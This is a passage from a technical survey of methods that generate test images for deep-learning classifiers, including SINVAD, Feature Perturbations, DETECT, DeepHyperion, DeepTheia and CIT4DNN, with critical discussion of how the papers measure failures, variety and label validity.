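The 2024 paper adds a large human study. Kang and colleagues took 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a similar dataset of handwritten letters. From each seed they made three images near the decision boundary between the same two classes. One came from SINVAD, one from the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack, and one from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a pixel attack that moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. About 300 people per dataset rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled each of the two classes.

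Kang and colleagues calculated two numbers from these ratings. The confusion score is

$$5 - |\text{rating for one class} - \text{rating for the other}|.$$

A clear 7 might be rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", which gives a confusion score of 1. An image halfway between a 7 and a 9 might be rated 3 for both, which gives a confusion score of 5. Static would also get a high confusion score because its two ratings would be equal, so Kang and colleagues added the ratings to check that the image shows something. The sum should be about 2 for static, compared with 6 for both the clear 7 and the halfway image.

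SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four (counting the seed) for 55% of the MNIST seeds and 58% of the EMNIST seeds. People also took longest over SINVAD's images, though on EMNIST the difference from FGSM was not statistically significant.

| Images | Sum of ratings, MNIST | Sum of ratings, EMNIST | Seconds to answer, MNIST | Seconds to answer, EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 6.24 | 6.44 | 6.13 | 6.64 |
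| Carlini-Wagner | 6.24 | 6.49 | 6.69 | 6.93 |
| FGSM | 6.15 | 6.38 | 6.90 | 7.19 |
| SINVAD | 6.12 | 6.55 | 7.20 | 7.35 |

The sums show that SINVAD's images are not meaningless, but images from pixel attacks got almost the same sums, so there is no evidence here that people recognise SINVAD's images better. Kang and colleagues rely on the confusion scores instead. They argue that a search that can change any pixel finds changes that fool only the classifier, whereas a search limited to realistic images can reach a good classifier's boundary only with an image that also confuses people. On this reasoning, the high confusion scores show that SINVAD searches among realistic images.

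That inference is reasonable, but it is a problem for anyone looking for true misclassifications. An image that people rate 3 for "7" and 3 for "9" has no single correct class, so the classifier cannot be wrong about it. If the inference holds, a better classifier and a better VAE make it more likely that SINVAD's results are ambiguous images rather than errors. People more often still saw the original class in the pixel attacks' images, which makes those images better evidence of an error, though of a kind that is unlikely to occur in ordinary use.

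### Finding classes that a network confuses

SINVAD can still be informative when single images are ambiguous. Kang and colleagues changed the objective so that the search had to reach a particular class, and they call the share of attempts that succeeded the escape rate. The rate is high for pairs such as 4 and 9, and low for pairs that look very different. Because it describes a pair of classes, it can be used without deciding what any one image shows.

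To test whether it reveals real defects, they mixed up a share $\alpha$ of the training labels between two classes, such as 0 and 1 or airliner and dog, and trained a network for each value of $\alpha$. They then measured how closely the escape rate and the ordinary test error followed $\alpha$:

| Dataset | Share of mixed labels | Correlation with escape rate | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
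| MNIST | up to 10% | 0.877 | 0.525 |
| MNIST | 20% or more | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-32 | up to 10% | 0.829 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-32 | 20% or more | 0.911 | 0.930 |

The escape rate gives an earlier warning than the test error, which tracks the damage well only once it is severe. But Kang and colleagues could compare each network with one trained on clean labels. A tester with only one network would not know whether a given escape rate indicates damage or just reflects how similar the two classes look.

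SINVAD also depends heavily on the VAE. With a very small latent space, a VAE can rebuild an unusual 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9, so the label is wrong before the search begins. On ImageNet-32, a ten-class classifier scored 67.4% on the original images, 59.5% after a large "very deep" VAE had encoded and decoded them, and 32.6% after a simple VAE had. Training the large model can require up to 99 GB of GPU memory. Kang and colleagues also warn that a VAE will seldom generate faces from groups that are rare in its training data, which makes SINVAD a poor tool for finding unfair treatment of those groups. Duan and colleagues still used SINVAD as a baseline in 2026.

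### How Feature Perturbations makes a test

Dunn and colleagues wanted to test full-size ImageNet classifiers, so they needed a generator that makes sharp, detailed images. They chose BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN that produces 512 × 512 pixel images. Each pair of a random vector $z$ and a class $y$ gives a new seed image $g(z,y)$ of known class, so the tester is not limited to the images in a labelled dataset.

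BigGAN computes its image in 18 layers, each of which takes in the previous layer's output:

$$g = g_{18} \circ g_{17} \circ \dots \circ g_1.$$

SINVAD changes only the vector that enters the decoder. Feature Perturbations also changes what the layers pass on to one another. If $o_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, the altered layer is

$$g'_i(o_{i-1}) = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i,$$

where $p_i$ holds one number for every activation in that output. The perturbed image is

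$$t(g(z,y),p) = (g'_{18} \circ \dots \circ g'_1)(z,y).$$

When every $p_i$ is zero, the result is the seed itself. The 2021 experiments applied changes only at the first six layers, and the other twelve processed their inputs as usual.

For the similarity constraint, Dunn and colleagues string all the elements of $p$ together into one long vector $\bar p$ and require

$$\|\bar p\|_2 < \epsilon.$$

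This is the same kind of distance that DLFuzz uses, but applied to activations instead of pixels. In practice, Dunn and colleagues found they did not have to penalise large changes. The search starts from zero and takes small steps, so the total is usually acceptably small when the prediction changes.

The search follows the gradient, which requires access to the internals of both the classifier and the generator. It aims at a particular wrong class $y_{target}$ and demands a margin of confidence $c$. With $x = t(g(z,y),p)$, the loss is

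$$L(p) = \max_{y' \neq y_{target}} f_{y'}(x) - f_{y_{target}}(x) + c,$$

and the search succeeds when $L(p) < 0$. Suppose the seed is a palace, the target is "castle" and $c = 0.2$. If the classifier gives "palace" 0.55 and "castle" 0.30, the loss is 0.55 − 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.45. At 0.40 and 0.50 the prediction is already wrong, but the loss is still 0.10, so the search goes on. At 0.30 and 0.62 the loss is −0.12 and the test is finished. SINVAD would have settled for the smallest change that altered the prediction. The margin ensures that the classifier is clearly wrong, if the image still shows a palace. One test took 0.8 minutes on average.

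### Why early layers can move an object

A GAN of this kind builds up an image from coarse to fine. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) uses a face generator alongside BigGAN. The face generator's first layers work on a 4 × 4 grid, and later layers enlarge it step by step to 512 × 512, so one cell of the first grid corresponds to an area at least 128 pixels wide. In such GANs, changing an early layer can alter the outline of a building or the position of a dog, and the later layers fill in stone, fur and shadows to match. Changing a late layer can only adjust details, such as the texture of a brick.

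A pixel attack's distance limit rules out moving a dog within an image, just as it rules out moving a digit by one pixel. For ImageNet, a typical limit on the $\ell_2$ distance is 3. Dunn and colleagues measured the distance between seed and test for 1,000 seeds, and all the distances were far above that limit. In many cases, at least one pixel had changed almost completely. These distances do not show whether the tests keep the class of their seeds. Dunn and colleagues cite a pixel change with an $\ell_2$ distance of 22 that turns an image into one of a different class.

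The 2020 paper measured how much each group of layers matters. The search limited the perturbation's size to 1 at first, then multiplied the limit by 1.03 and added 0.1 after each step, so it reached about 16 after 50 steps and 80 after 100. The search stopped when the classifier predicted the target, a randomly chosen wrong class. A larger final perturbation therefore means a more robust classifier. Two of the four classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand worst-case pixel changes.

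| Classifier | First 6 layers | Middle 6 layers | Last 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 ($\ell_2$) | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 ($\ell_\infty$) | 29 | 22 | 102 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. In the last column, adversarial training made the classifier many times more robust. In the first column, it made the classifier less robust, and changes to shape and layout fooled it at about a third of the usual size. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks have learned to ignore fine texture and therefore depend more on coarse features, including unreliable ones. They found no such loss on MNIST, perhaps because digits have few coarse features.

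Adversarial training also lowered the two networks' ordinary accuracy, which may account for part of the difference. They score 58% and 55% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the standard ResNet50. Even so, a developer who tested only with pixel attacks would see a clear improvement in a classifier that had become worse at handling changes of shape and layout.

### Classifiers with a planted fault

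Nobody knows all the faults in a real classifier, so it is hard to say what share of them a generator finds. Dunn and colleagues therefore planted faults. For each of eight pairs of classes, they picked several hundred ImageNet pictures, some with deliberately wrong labels, so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label. In one set, every building was labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They trained a classifier on the set and checked with held-out pictures that it had learned the bias.

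They then generated 200 tests per classifier, 100 in each direction, and compared every test with its seed by eye. A test counted as showing the fault if the feature had noticeably changed in the expected direction, for instance if the sky had clouded over when a "palace" became a "castle".

| Planted fault | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
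| Palace if clear sky, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if sloping down, ballpoint pen if sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle on right, cup if on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if strong colours, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if leaves present, lemon if absent | 69% | 11% |

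Over all 1,600 tests, the share is 44%. This is a good result, because the search had no information about the planted feature and looked only for a confident wrong answer. Dunn and colleagues suggest that where the figures are low, the classifier may have learned another cue that accompanies the intended one, or BigGAN may be unable to make the change. BigGAN can remove leaves from around an orange but rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves, which probably explains the drop from 69% to 11%.

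They argue that the exact percentages matter less than being well above zero, which is what they say existing methods would score. That is fair for pixel attacks with a tight limit. But the table has no column for a classifier without the planted fault. BigGAN may tend to add clouds whenever it makes a palace more castle-like, because photographs of castles often have cloudy skies. Some of the 67% would then be unrelated to the planted fault. The people judging the images also knew which feature to look for. It would be much harder to discover the handle rule from 15 images in 100 without knowing it beforehand.

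### Failures in an unmodified classifier

Dunn and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B4, which had no planted fault and belonged to the most accurate family of ImageNet classifiers at the time. The method produced at least 200 failing tests for each pair of classes. The causes were much harder to name, because seeds and tests differed in many small ways and no simple rule like the one about the sky explained the differences. They expected this, since a network need not rely on features that people have words for. The tests show that the classifier fails but give a developer little idea of what to fix.

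They ran both sets of tests on the two adversarially trained networks to find out whether these failures are of a different kind from those caused by pixel attacks. If both sets exposed the same weakness, training against pixel changes should help equally with both.

| Classifier for which the tests were made | Share of pixel tests classified correctly | Share of feature tests classified correctly |
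|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
| ResNet50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

The first row is more informative. The two networks classify 58% and 55% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, so the pixel tests for EfficientNet-B4 barely lowered their accuracy, while the feature tests halved it. Some of that drop may come from tests that no longer show their original class, since a network that recognises the new class would be marked wrong. But if a fifth of the tests had changed class, that alone should lower accuracy only to about 45%.

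This supports the claim that Feature Perturbations finds faults that pixel attacks miss. The paper's broader claim, that no existing method could find them, is based on a literature review. Dunn and colleagues did not experimentally compare Feature Perturbations with a method that searches only a generator's input, as SINVAD does. Their best evidence for the broader claim is the 2020 comparison of layers, in which the same classifier responded very differently to changes in the generator's early, middle and late layers.

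### How often the label survives

With changes this large, the classifier's answer might be right for the new image. To address this concern, Dunn and colleagues cite their 2020 study, in which people judged that about 80% of the tests still had their seed's label. Five judges first voted on whether the seed showed the intended class. If a majority said it did, the judges in that majority then voted on whether the perturbed image showed the same class, showed something else, was unclear or showed nothing meaningful.

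Dunn and colleagues argue that 80% is enough to reveal faults. A tester who wants a higher share can lower $\epsilon$, which takes more computation per test. They also argue that the images need not be realistic. If a classifier labels an odd-looking palace correctly but changes its answer to "castle" when clouds appear, it is relying on the wrong features.

This argument works for the planted faults. A tester looks through 200 tests for a recurring change, and a pattern such as the clouding sky remains visible even if 40 of them no longer match their labels. The argument works less well for measuring a failure rate or for retraining with the inherited labels, because one label in five would be wrong.

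The 80% figure is probably also too high for the 2021 experiments, because the judges had rejected an average of 53 of 192 seeds (28%) before the count began. The 2021 method has no such filter and treats BigGAN's intended class as correct. If 72 of 100 seeds are recognisable and 80% of those keep their label, only about 58 of the 100 tests are true misclassifications.

The seed's class and the target class were also easier to tell apart in 2020. The search picked its target at random from 1,000 classes, so it might try to get a volcano classified as a "goldfish", a label few people would give the image. In 2021 the pairs were wolf and husky, castle and palace, or screen and monitor. With classes this similar, a modest change can make the new label correct, and people may disagree even about the seed. Finally, the judges in 2020 saw the seed and its label next to the perturbed image, which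 may have inclined them to say that the class was the same. Riccio and Tonella later had people judge images from both SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, independently of the methods' developers.

### Changing one feature at a time

Feature Perturbations changes a huge number of activations at once, and a person then has to work out which visible difference mattered. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, January 2026) changes a single feature at a time and uses a program to sort the results. Its tool, DETECT, uses StyleGAN, a GAN that converts its random input into "style" values that control each layer. DETECT's version has 9,088 of these values, called channels. Many of them affect one recognisable property, such as eyebrow height or the colour of the light, although the separation is imperfect.

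Chen and colleagues call a feature relevant if changing it can change the correct label. For a classifier that detects glasses, the glasses themselves are relevant and the eyebrows are not. An irrelevant feature $\phi$ is spurious if changing it alone shifts the classifier's raw score for the target class by more than a threshold:

$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ differ only in $\phi$, and $F_t$ is the score before softmax. In the experiments on spurious features, $\tau$ was 40% of the original score.

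DETECT generates a random face and uses gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects the score. It keeps the 15 most influential channels in each early or middle layer and 5 in each of the finest layers. It then moves one channel at a time by a fixed step, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence, and records the channels that pass the threshold.

A vision-language model, which can answer written questions about pictures, compares the original image, the altered image and a map of their differences, and reports whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. DETECT classifies each channel by majority vote over several images. For relevant channels, it continues the search up to the decision boundary, and the vision-language model relabels the resulting images as glasses, no glasses or ambiguous. Chen and colleagues compared the answers of several vision-language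 models with those of 69 human annotators and chose a small model that agreed well with the annotators.

The main experiment compared two classifiers that detect glasses in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. One was a ResNet50 with all its weights trained for the task. The other was SWAG, a vision transformer (a different network design) with only its last layers trained, which Chen and colleagues chose because earlier work had reported it to be robust to spurious features. Their test accuracies were nearly the same, but DETECT, run on 88 seeds, found a clear difference:

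| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential changes to relevant features | 329 | 55 |
| Influential changes to spurious features | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant share of influential channels | 0.65 | 0.41 |

79% of the changes that strongly affected ResNet50 involved the glasses, compared with 33% for SWAG. ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames, while SWAG responded more to the width of the face and the lighting. The two networks differ in both design and training, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible. The last row is a little uncertain, because the published counts of relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number of channels analysed, so some channels must have been counted as both.

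Chen and colleagues tried an older technique, SpRAy, on the same problem. It makes a heat map of the pixels that influenced each prediction and groups similar maps. Most of the maps highlighted the area around the eyes, which could mean that the classifier used the glasses or the eyebrows. DETECT can distinguish these explanations by changing one without the other, which is its clearest advantage. It works even when the classifier's answers are nearly all correct.

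DETECT was also fast as a general test generator. On the glasses task it took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 97 for Mimicry, an earlier tool that mixes latent vectors from different classes, and DETECT's images stayed closer to the originals. Chen and colleagues left out the check for relevance on the dog breed and car tasks. DETECT was again faster than Mimicry, but it got no closer to the decision boundary on dog breeds and ended up farther from it on cars. A car detector may need larger changes than changing one channel can produce.

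They also retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of 80% original and 20% generated images. Accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on CelebA stayed at 99.7%. The held-out images came from the same generator as the generated training images and got their labels from the same vision-language model, so the gain may not carry over to photographs of people with unusual eyebrows.

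A spurious feature in this sense is weaker evidence of a fault than a misclassification. The classifier can still be right when the score falls by 40%, and some loss of confidence may be harmless. The method also misses faults that appear only when two features change together, such as a new hairstyle in dim light. Feature Perturbations could in principle find these faults.

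## DeepHyperion and CIT4DNN: making variety the goal of the search

A thousand failing images may all reveal the same weakness. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations search for images that the classifier gets wrong, and once they find an easy way to cause an error, they may repeat it with many seeds. To avoid this, DeepHyperion spreads its tests over features that people can name, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, and CIT4DNN spreads them over the latent space of a VAE.

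### What "varied" can mean

In this invented example, a generator has found six images of the digit 5 that a classifier gets wrong. A tester would normally not know the values in the last column.

| Image | Stroke | Slant | Prediction | Reason for the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thin | left | 3 | misses faint strokes |
| 2 | thin | upright | 3 | misses faint strokes |
| 3 | thin | right | 9 | misses faint strokes |
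| 4 | thin | right | 3 | misses faint strokes |
| 5 | thick | upright | 6 | takes a nearly closed curve for a loop |
| 6 | thick | upright | 6 | takes a nearly closed curve for a loop |

The failures fall into three wrong classes. They fill four of the six cells made by combining two kinds of stroke with three kinds of slant, and they happen for only two reasons. A developer mostly wants to know the number of reasons, but a program can directly calculate only the number of wrong classes and the number of filled cells.

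The average LPIPS distance between images is easy to calculate too, but it also rises with harmless differences. Counting wrong classes is crude, since a 5 can only be mistaken for nine other digits, and one wrong class can have many causes. The number of filled cells is easier to interpret, but it depends on which features someone chose and how finely they divided them. Counting combinations of latent factors doesn't require anyone to choose features, but a latent coordinate may not match anything people can name. Clustering the failures comes closest to counting the reasons for them, but it assumes that images with similar features and similar wrong predictions fail for the same reason.

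### DeepJanus: digits as editable drawings

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, uses a tracing program to turn each MNIST digit into a vector drawing made of Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. DeepJanus moves some of these points slightly and converts the drawing back into a 28 × 28 image that still looks like a pen stroke.

DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar digits, one that the classifier gets right and one it gets wrong, so the decision boundary runs between them. It also rewards pairs for being far from other pairs, which spreads them along the boundary. But it gives the tester only the pairs, without describing what the failures have in common.

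### DeepHyperion: the best test in each cell

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) kept the vector drawings but made filling a map of readable features the goal of the search. To choose the features, three of the researchers looked at 30 MNIST digits and agreed on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity (how broken the line is) and rotation. They then rated 600 more digits and looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, the distance between consecutive sections of the digit correlated with discontinuity at 0.90, and the slope of a line fitted through the digit correlated with rotation at 0.43. Their best formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05, so they dropped that feature.

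The map uses two features at a time. If $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, the image's position along that axis is

$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i f_i \rfloor,$$

where $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the cells. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a digit with 107 light pixels has position 10 on the boldness axis.

Each image also gets a fitness, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Lower is better for the search, and a negative value means a failure. The search works as follows:

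1. Place a varied set of seed digits on the map, keeping only the one with the lowest fitness in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly move the control points of its digit.
3. Calculate the new digit's features and fitness.
4. Put the new digit in its cell if the cell is empty or if its fitness is lower than the current occupant's.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

Suppose the cell for thin, left-leaning 5s contains a digit with a fitness of 0.20, and the tool changes it into a thicker digit with a fitness of 0.45. An ordinary search would reject the new digit because its fitness is worse. DeepHyperion keeps it if the cell for thick, left-leaning 5s is empty, because digits compete only within their own cell. This prevents the search from focusing entirely on a weakness that is easy to find.

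Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a classifier with a reported accuracy of 99.8%, starting from 900 images of the digit 5. They gave each tool an hour and repeated the experiment 30 times.

| Tool and features | Average number of failures in one hour |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
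| DLFuzz | 111 |
| DeepJanus | 43 |

These totals are a poor measure of variety. The maps had at most 25 × 25 = 625 cells, so the 7,292 failures in the first row average more than eleven per cell. The number of cells with at least one failure is a better measure. It exceeded 100 for every pair of features, and for rotation and boldness DeepHyperion had over 250 more such cells than the next best tool.

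The comparison put DeepJanus at a disadvantage because it reports only its final pairs and discards many of the images it makes during the search. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, later counted the discarded images too. DeepHyperion and an improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, still filled the most cells on MNIST, but their lead was at most threefold, compared with up to eightfold in the first study. DeepHyperion-CS is more likely to mutate images that have already helped the search reach new cells. It found failures in more than 200 cells for each pair of features, and both versions overtook the other tools within three minutes.

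The map can also show what share of the images generated for each cell failed. Thin, left-leaning 5s failed very often, so a developer can see clearly which training examples to add. DeepAtash, another tool from the same thesis, generates many different failures for a chosen cell. A developer who already knows the weak spot needs such a set for retraining, even though these failures vary less than those from across the map.

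### What the map does to labels

Neither DeepHyperion nor DeepHyperion-CS limits how far a digit may differ from its seed, except that the control points must stay inside the image. Each change is small, but both tools can change the same digit repeatedly, so a 5 may eventually become a 6.

The fitness function encourages changes to the digit itself. A slightly odd 5 that the classifier reads as a 6 might score −0.1, while a clean 6 that descends from a 5 might score −0.9. The search would keep the clean 6 for that cell, although the classifier is right about it. Zohdinasab and colleagues observe that bold 5s are hard to recognise when part of the figure forms a circle, because they can pass for a 6 or a 9. The classifier is probably right about some of these. The paper reports no human check of the labels, so the 7,292 failures are changed predictions, and an unknown number of them are true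 misclassifications.

A dark region on the map is still a useful warning, but it may mean either that the classifier is weak there or that the mutations there tend to turn 5s into other digits. A tester could find out which by looking at a few images from each region, and the map makes them easy to choose.

### DeepTheia: features without names

Counting light pixels works for white digits on black, but nobody has a similar list of features for photographs of pizza, so Zohdinasab's DeepTheia finds the features automatically. It runs each image through the classifier under test, or through VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, and records the outputs of an inner layer. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions along which these outputs vary most across a set of training images, and these directions become the axes of the map.

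DeepTheia still uses vector drawings to change MNIST digits. For ImageNet, it uses a version of Stable Diffusion that Zohdinasab fine-tuned on the class in question. The model takes a photograph and a short description naming the class, such as "A photo of pizza", and produces a variation of the photograph.

Zohdinasab measured how well the cells separate failures from correct predictions. If $p_f$ is the share of images in a cell that the classifier gets wrong and $p_c$ the share it gets right, the cell's impurity is

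$$1 - (p_f^2 + p_c^2).$$

A cell with nine failures and one correct prediction has an impurity of 0.18, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. The runs took one hour for MNIST and three for each ImageNet class.

| Images | Features from | Cells filled | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5s | people (DeepHyperion-CS, three pairs of features) | 269–289 | 0.031–0.083 |
| MNIST 5s | classifier under test | 263 | 0.028 |
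| MNIST 5s | VGG16 | 346 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet pizzas | classifier under test | 146 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet pizzas | VGG16 | 185 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | classifier under test | 164 | 0.061 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | VGG16 | 159 | 0.047 |

On MNIST, the automatic features did about as well as those people chose, without anyone having to rate 630 digits. But the features depend on a good network. When Zohdinasab took them from a deliberately weakened digit classifier, the average impurity rose to 0.169.

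Low impurity does not by itself show that failures are neatly grouped. A cell with only one image always has an impurity of zero, and about 40% of the cells had only one image. Cells are also very pure when the classifier is nearly always right. Zohdinasab does not report how many failures DeepTheia found, so the ImageNet results may reflect many neatly grouped failures or very few failures.

The ImageNet tests were also less varied than the photographs in the training set, which filled between 229 and 276 cells of the same kind of map. Either the diffusion model's variations stay close to the originals, or three hours is too short to make enough of them.

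People could at least see that images in the same cell were similar. Zohdinasab showed them four images from one cell next to four from cells far apart, and in 78% of the answers they judged the first group more alike. But seeing that four pizzas look alike is easier than naming the feature they share, and a developer needs that name to know what to photograph. Zohdinasab also argues that the description given to the diffusion model ensures that the images still match their labels, but did not measure how often they do.

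### Covering every pair without trying everything

CIT4DNN bases its approach to variety on combinatorial testing, a method for testing programs with too many settings to try every combination. Many faults depend on only two or three settings, so a small set of tests can find them if it covers every combination of values for each pair or triple of settings.

Take three properties of a handwritten digit with two values each: a thin or thick stroke, a left or right slant, and a small or large size. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

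| Test | Stroke | Slant | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thin | left | small |
| 2 | thin | right | large |
| 3 | thick | left | large |
| 4 | thick | right | small |

There are twelve pairs of values, and each test covers three of them. If the classifier fails on all thin, left-leaning digits, test 1 reveals the fault. If it fails only when a thin, left-leaning digit is also large, none of the four tests reveals it, and the tester would have to cover all triples, which here are all eight combinations. A table of tests like this one is called a covering array. It is *t*-way if it covers every combination of *t* values from different columns.

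The saving grows with the number of properties. CIT4DNN's VAE for MNIST has nine latent coordinates, and the tool divides each into 20 intervals, which gives $20^9$, or 512 billion, full combinations. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine coordinates and $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of intervals for each choice, so at most 672,000 triples need covering. Each test covers 84 of them. CIT4DNN's array has about 14,700 rows, compared with a theoretical minimum of 8,000 if every triple is possible.

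### How CIT4DNN makes a test

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, use a latent space whose coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution. They build on Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's *Input Distribution Coverage*, which uses a VAE's latent space to measure how much of the training distribution a set of tests covers. CIT4DNN generates the tests from the latent space. It divides each coordinate into equally probable intervals, which are narrow near zero and wide at the ends. For each row of the covering array, it picks a point inside the listed intervals and decodes that point into an image.

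The tester can also restrict CIT4DNN to rare images. In nine dimensions, most latent vectors lie about 3 units from the centre, so rare images come from vectors much closer or much farther away. If a point falls outside the permitted range of distances, a constraint solver finds another that satisfies both the row and the range.

These images aren't made from a seed image, so they have no label to inherit. Dola and colleagues instead use differential testing, with two classifiers for each dataset. In the table, "common" covers 99% of the latent distribution, and "rare" covers a part that about one random sample in 10,000 would fall in.

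| Dataset | Common: tests and disagreements | Time | Rare: tests and disagreements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,658, of which 768 (5%) | 15 s | 16,073, of which 3,145 (20%) | 74 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 17,777, of which 4,341 (24%) | 24 s | 18,366, of which 4,953 (27%) | 110 s |
| SVHN | 29,702, of which 5,537 (19%) | 95 s | 29,717, of which 7,320 (25%) | 481 s |

CIT4DNN reaches rare images very quickly, whereas random sampling drew 1.5 billion MNIST vectors in an hour and covered only 88% of the rare triples. The covering array depends only on the size of the latent space and the tester's settings, so the tool can reuse it for another dataset. It can also reorder the array's columns to get thousands of new tests with the same coverage.

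Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, which ran for five hours on a graphics processor. On common MNIST images, SINVAD found 842 disagreements and CIT4DNN found 671. With one more reordering of the columns, CIT4DNN found 1,339 in a total of 50 seconds. On rare images, it found more than 50 times as many as SINVAD on every dataset, though SINVAD was not designed to find them.

The CIT4DNN paper also places its digits on DeepHyperion's maps. Its common and rare tests together took less than two minutes to generate and filled more cells than DeepHyperion-CS did in an hour, though DeepHyperion-CS had to divide that hour among all ten digits. This is strong evidence of variety because the maps use the competing tool's features. But the comparison counts every cell that contains an image, whether or not the classifier fails on it.

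*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation for Testing* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for targeting rare inputs instead of the model's weaknesses. That description is fair, but CIT4DNN makes 14,658 tests in 15 seconds, so it matters little if most of them expose no failures, at least when nobody has to look at them.

### Are the disagreements errors?

The two Fashion-MNIST classifiers have accuracies of 93.6% and 92.3%, so on ordinary test images they can disagree at most about 14% of the time, the sum of their error rates. They disagreed on 24% of CIT4DNN's common images. For MNIST and SVHN, the limits are 2.4% and 8.3%, and the observed rates were more than double those. So even the common images are much harder than real ones. Some probably expose real weaknesses, but others may be blurred shapes between two classes, for which neither answer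 is wrong.

The doubt is greater for rare images. Dola and colleagues found that CIT4DNN's images were as realistic as random samples from the same VAE, but they checked only common ones. They expect images from too far out in the latent space to stop resembling the training data, and they leave finding that point to future work. The fourfold rise in disagreements on MNIST may therefore partly reflect images that are no longer digits.

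Tests that cover the whole latent space can also miss some kinds of real images. If the VAE cannot produce a certain style of handwriting, no combination of latent coordinates will test the classifier on that style. Dola and colleagues used a network's features to check how many real test images had at least one VAE-generated image nearby, and found 75% for MNIST, 57% for Fashion-MNIST and 77% for SVHN.

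### Do varied images reveal varied faults?

DeepHyperion and CIT4DNN both assume that different-looking images are more likely to fail for different reasons. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption using five classifiers and ordinary images from four datasets. Because many misclassified images fail for the same reason, they grouped those with similar features and similar mispredictions, and counted each cluster, rather than each image, as one fault.

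They compared three measures of variety, and geometric diversity did best. VGG16 turns each image into a list of features, and the lists for a set $S$ form the rows of a matrix $V_S$. The geometric diversity is

$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^T),$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with two features each, it is the squared area of a parallelogram. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give only 0.01. Two identical lists give 0 however varied the rest of the set is, so the tester has to remove duplicates first.

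Sets with higher geometric diversity tended to contain more faults. Neuron coverage and its variants correlated with neither faults nor diversity, which adds to the evidence against using them to guide a search. Geometric diversity is also faster to calculate and doesn't require access to the classifier.

This supports the assumption, but part of the correlation may come from the method. The clustering also uses image features, so a more spread-out set in feature space tends to include failures from more clusters, whatever their causes. The study also used real images, whereas a generator can increase the volume by making images unlike any in the dataset. A search for geometric diversity could therefore drift towards invalid images, much as a search for neuron coverage does.

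Variety alone also doesn't make a test fail. DeepGD, a tool Aghababaeyan developed in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* (2024), selects unlabelled images for people to label, favouring those that are both diverse and likely to reveal faults. CIT4DNN could benefit from a similar step, because it produces thousands of disagreements and only people can tell which are errors.

It is also uncertain whether a cluster corresponds to one cause. Zohdinasab grouped the same misclassified inputs by their cells on a feature map and by heat maps of the pixels or words that most influenced the prediction. The groupings were quite different, so the number of clusters depends on how one describes the images. Zohdinasab also collected 48 questionnaires about the explanations these methods gave, and in 28% of cases the respondents found none of the explanations useful. The number of clusters can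 help to compare two sets of tests if the clustering method stays the same, but it is not a reliable count of a classifier's faults.

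## Validity judged by people and by automatic validators

A changed prediction or a disagreement between classifiers is evidence of an error only after someone has looked at the image. Riccio and Tonella produced images with five generators and paid 220 people on a crowdsourcing platform to say what the images showed. Of the five, DeepXplore and DLFuzz make small pixel changes guided by neuron coverage, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations search inside a generative model, and Riccio and Tonella's own DeepJanus edits digits as vector drawings.

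### Five generators and 220 assessors

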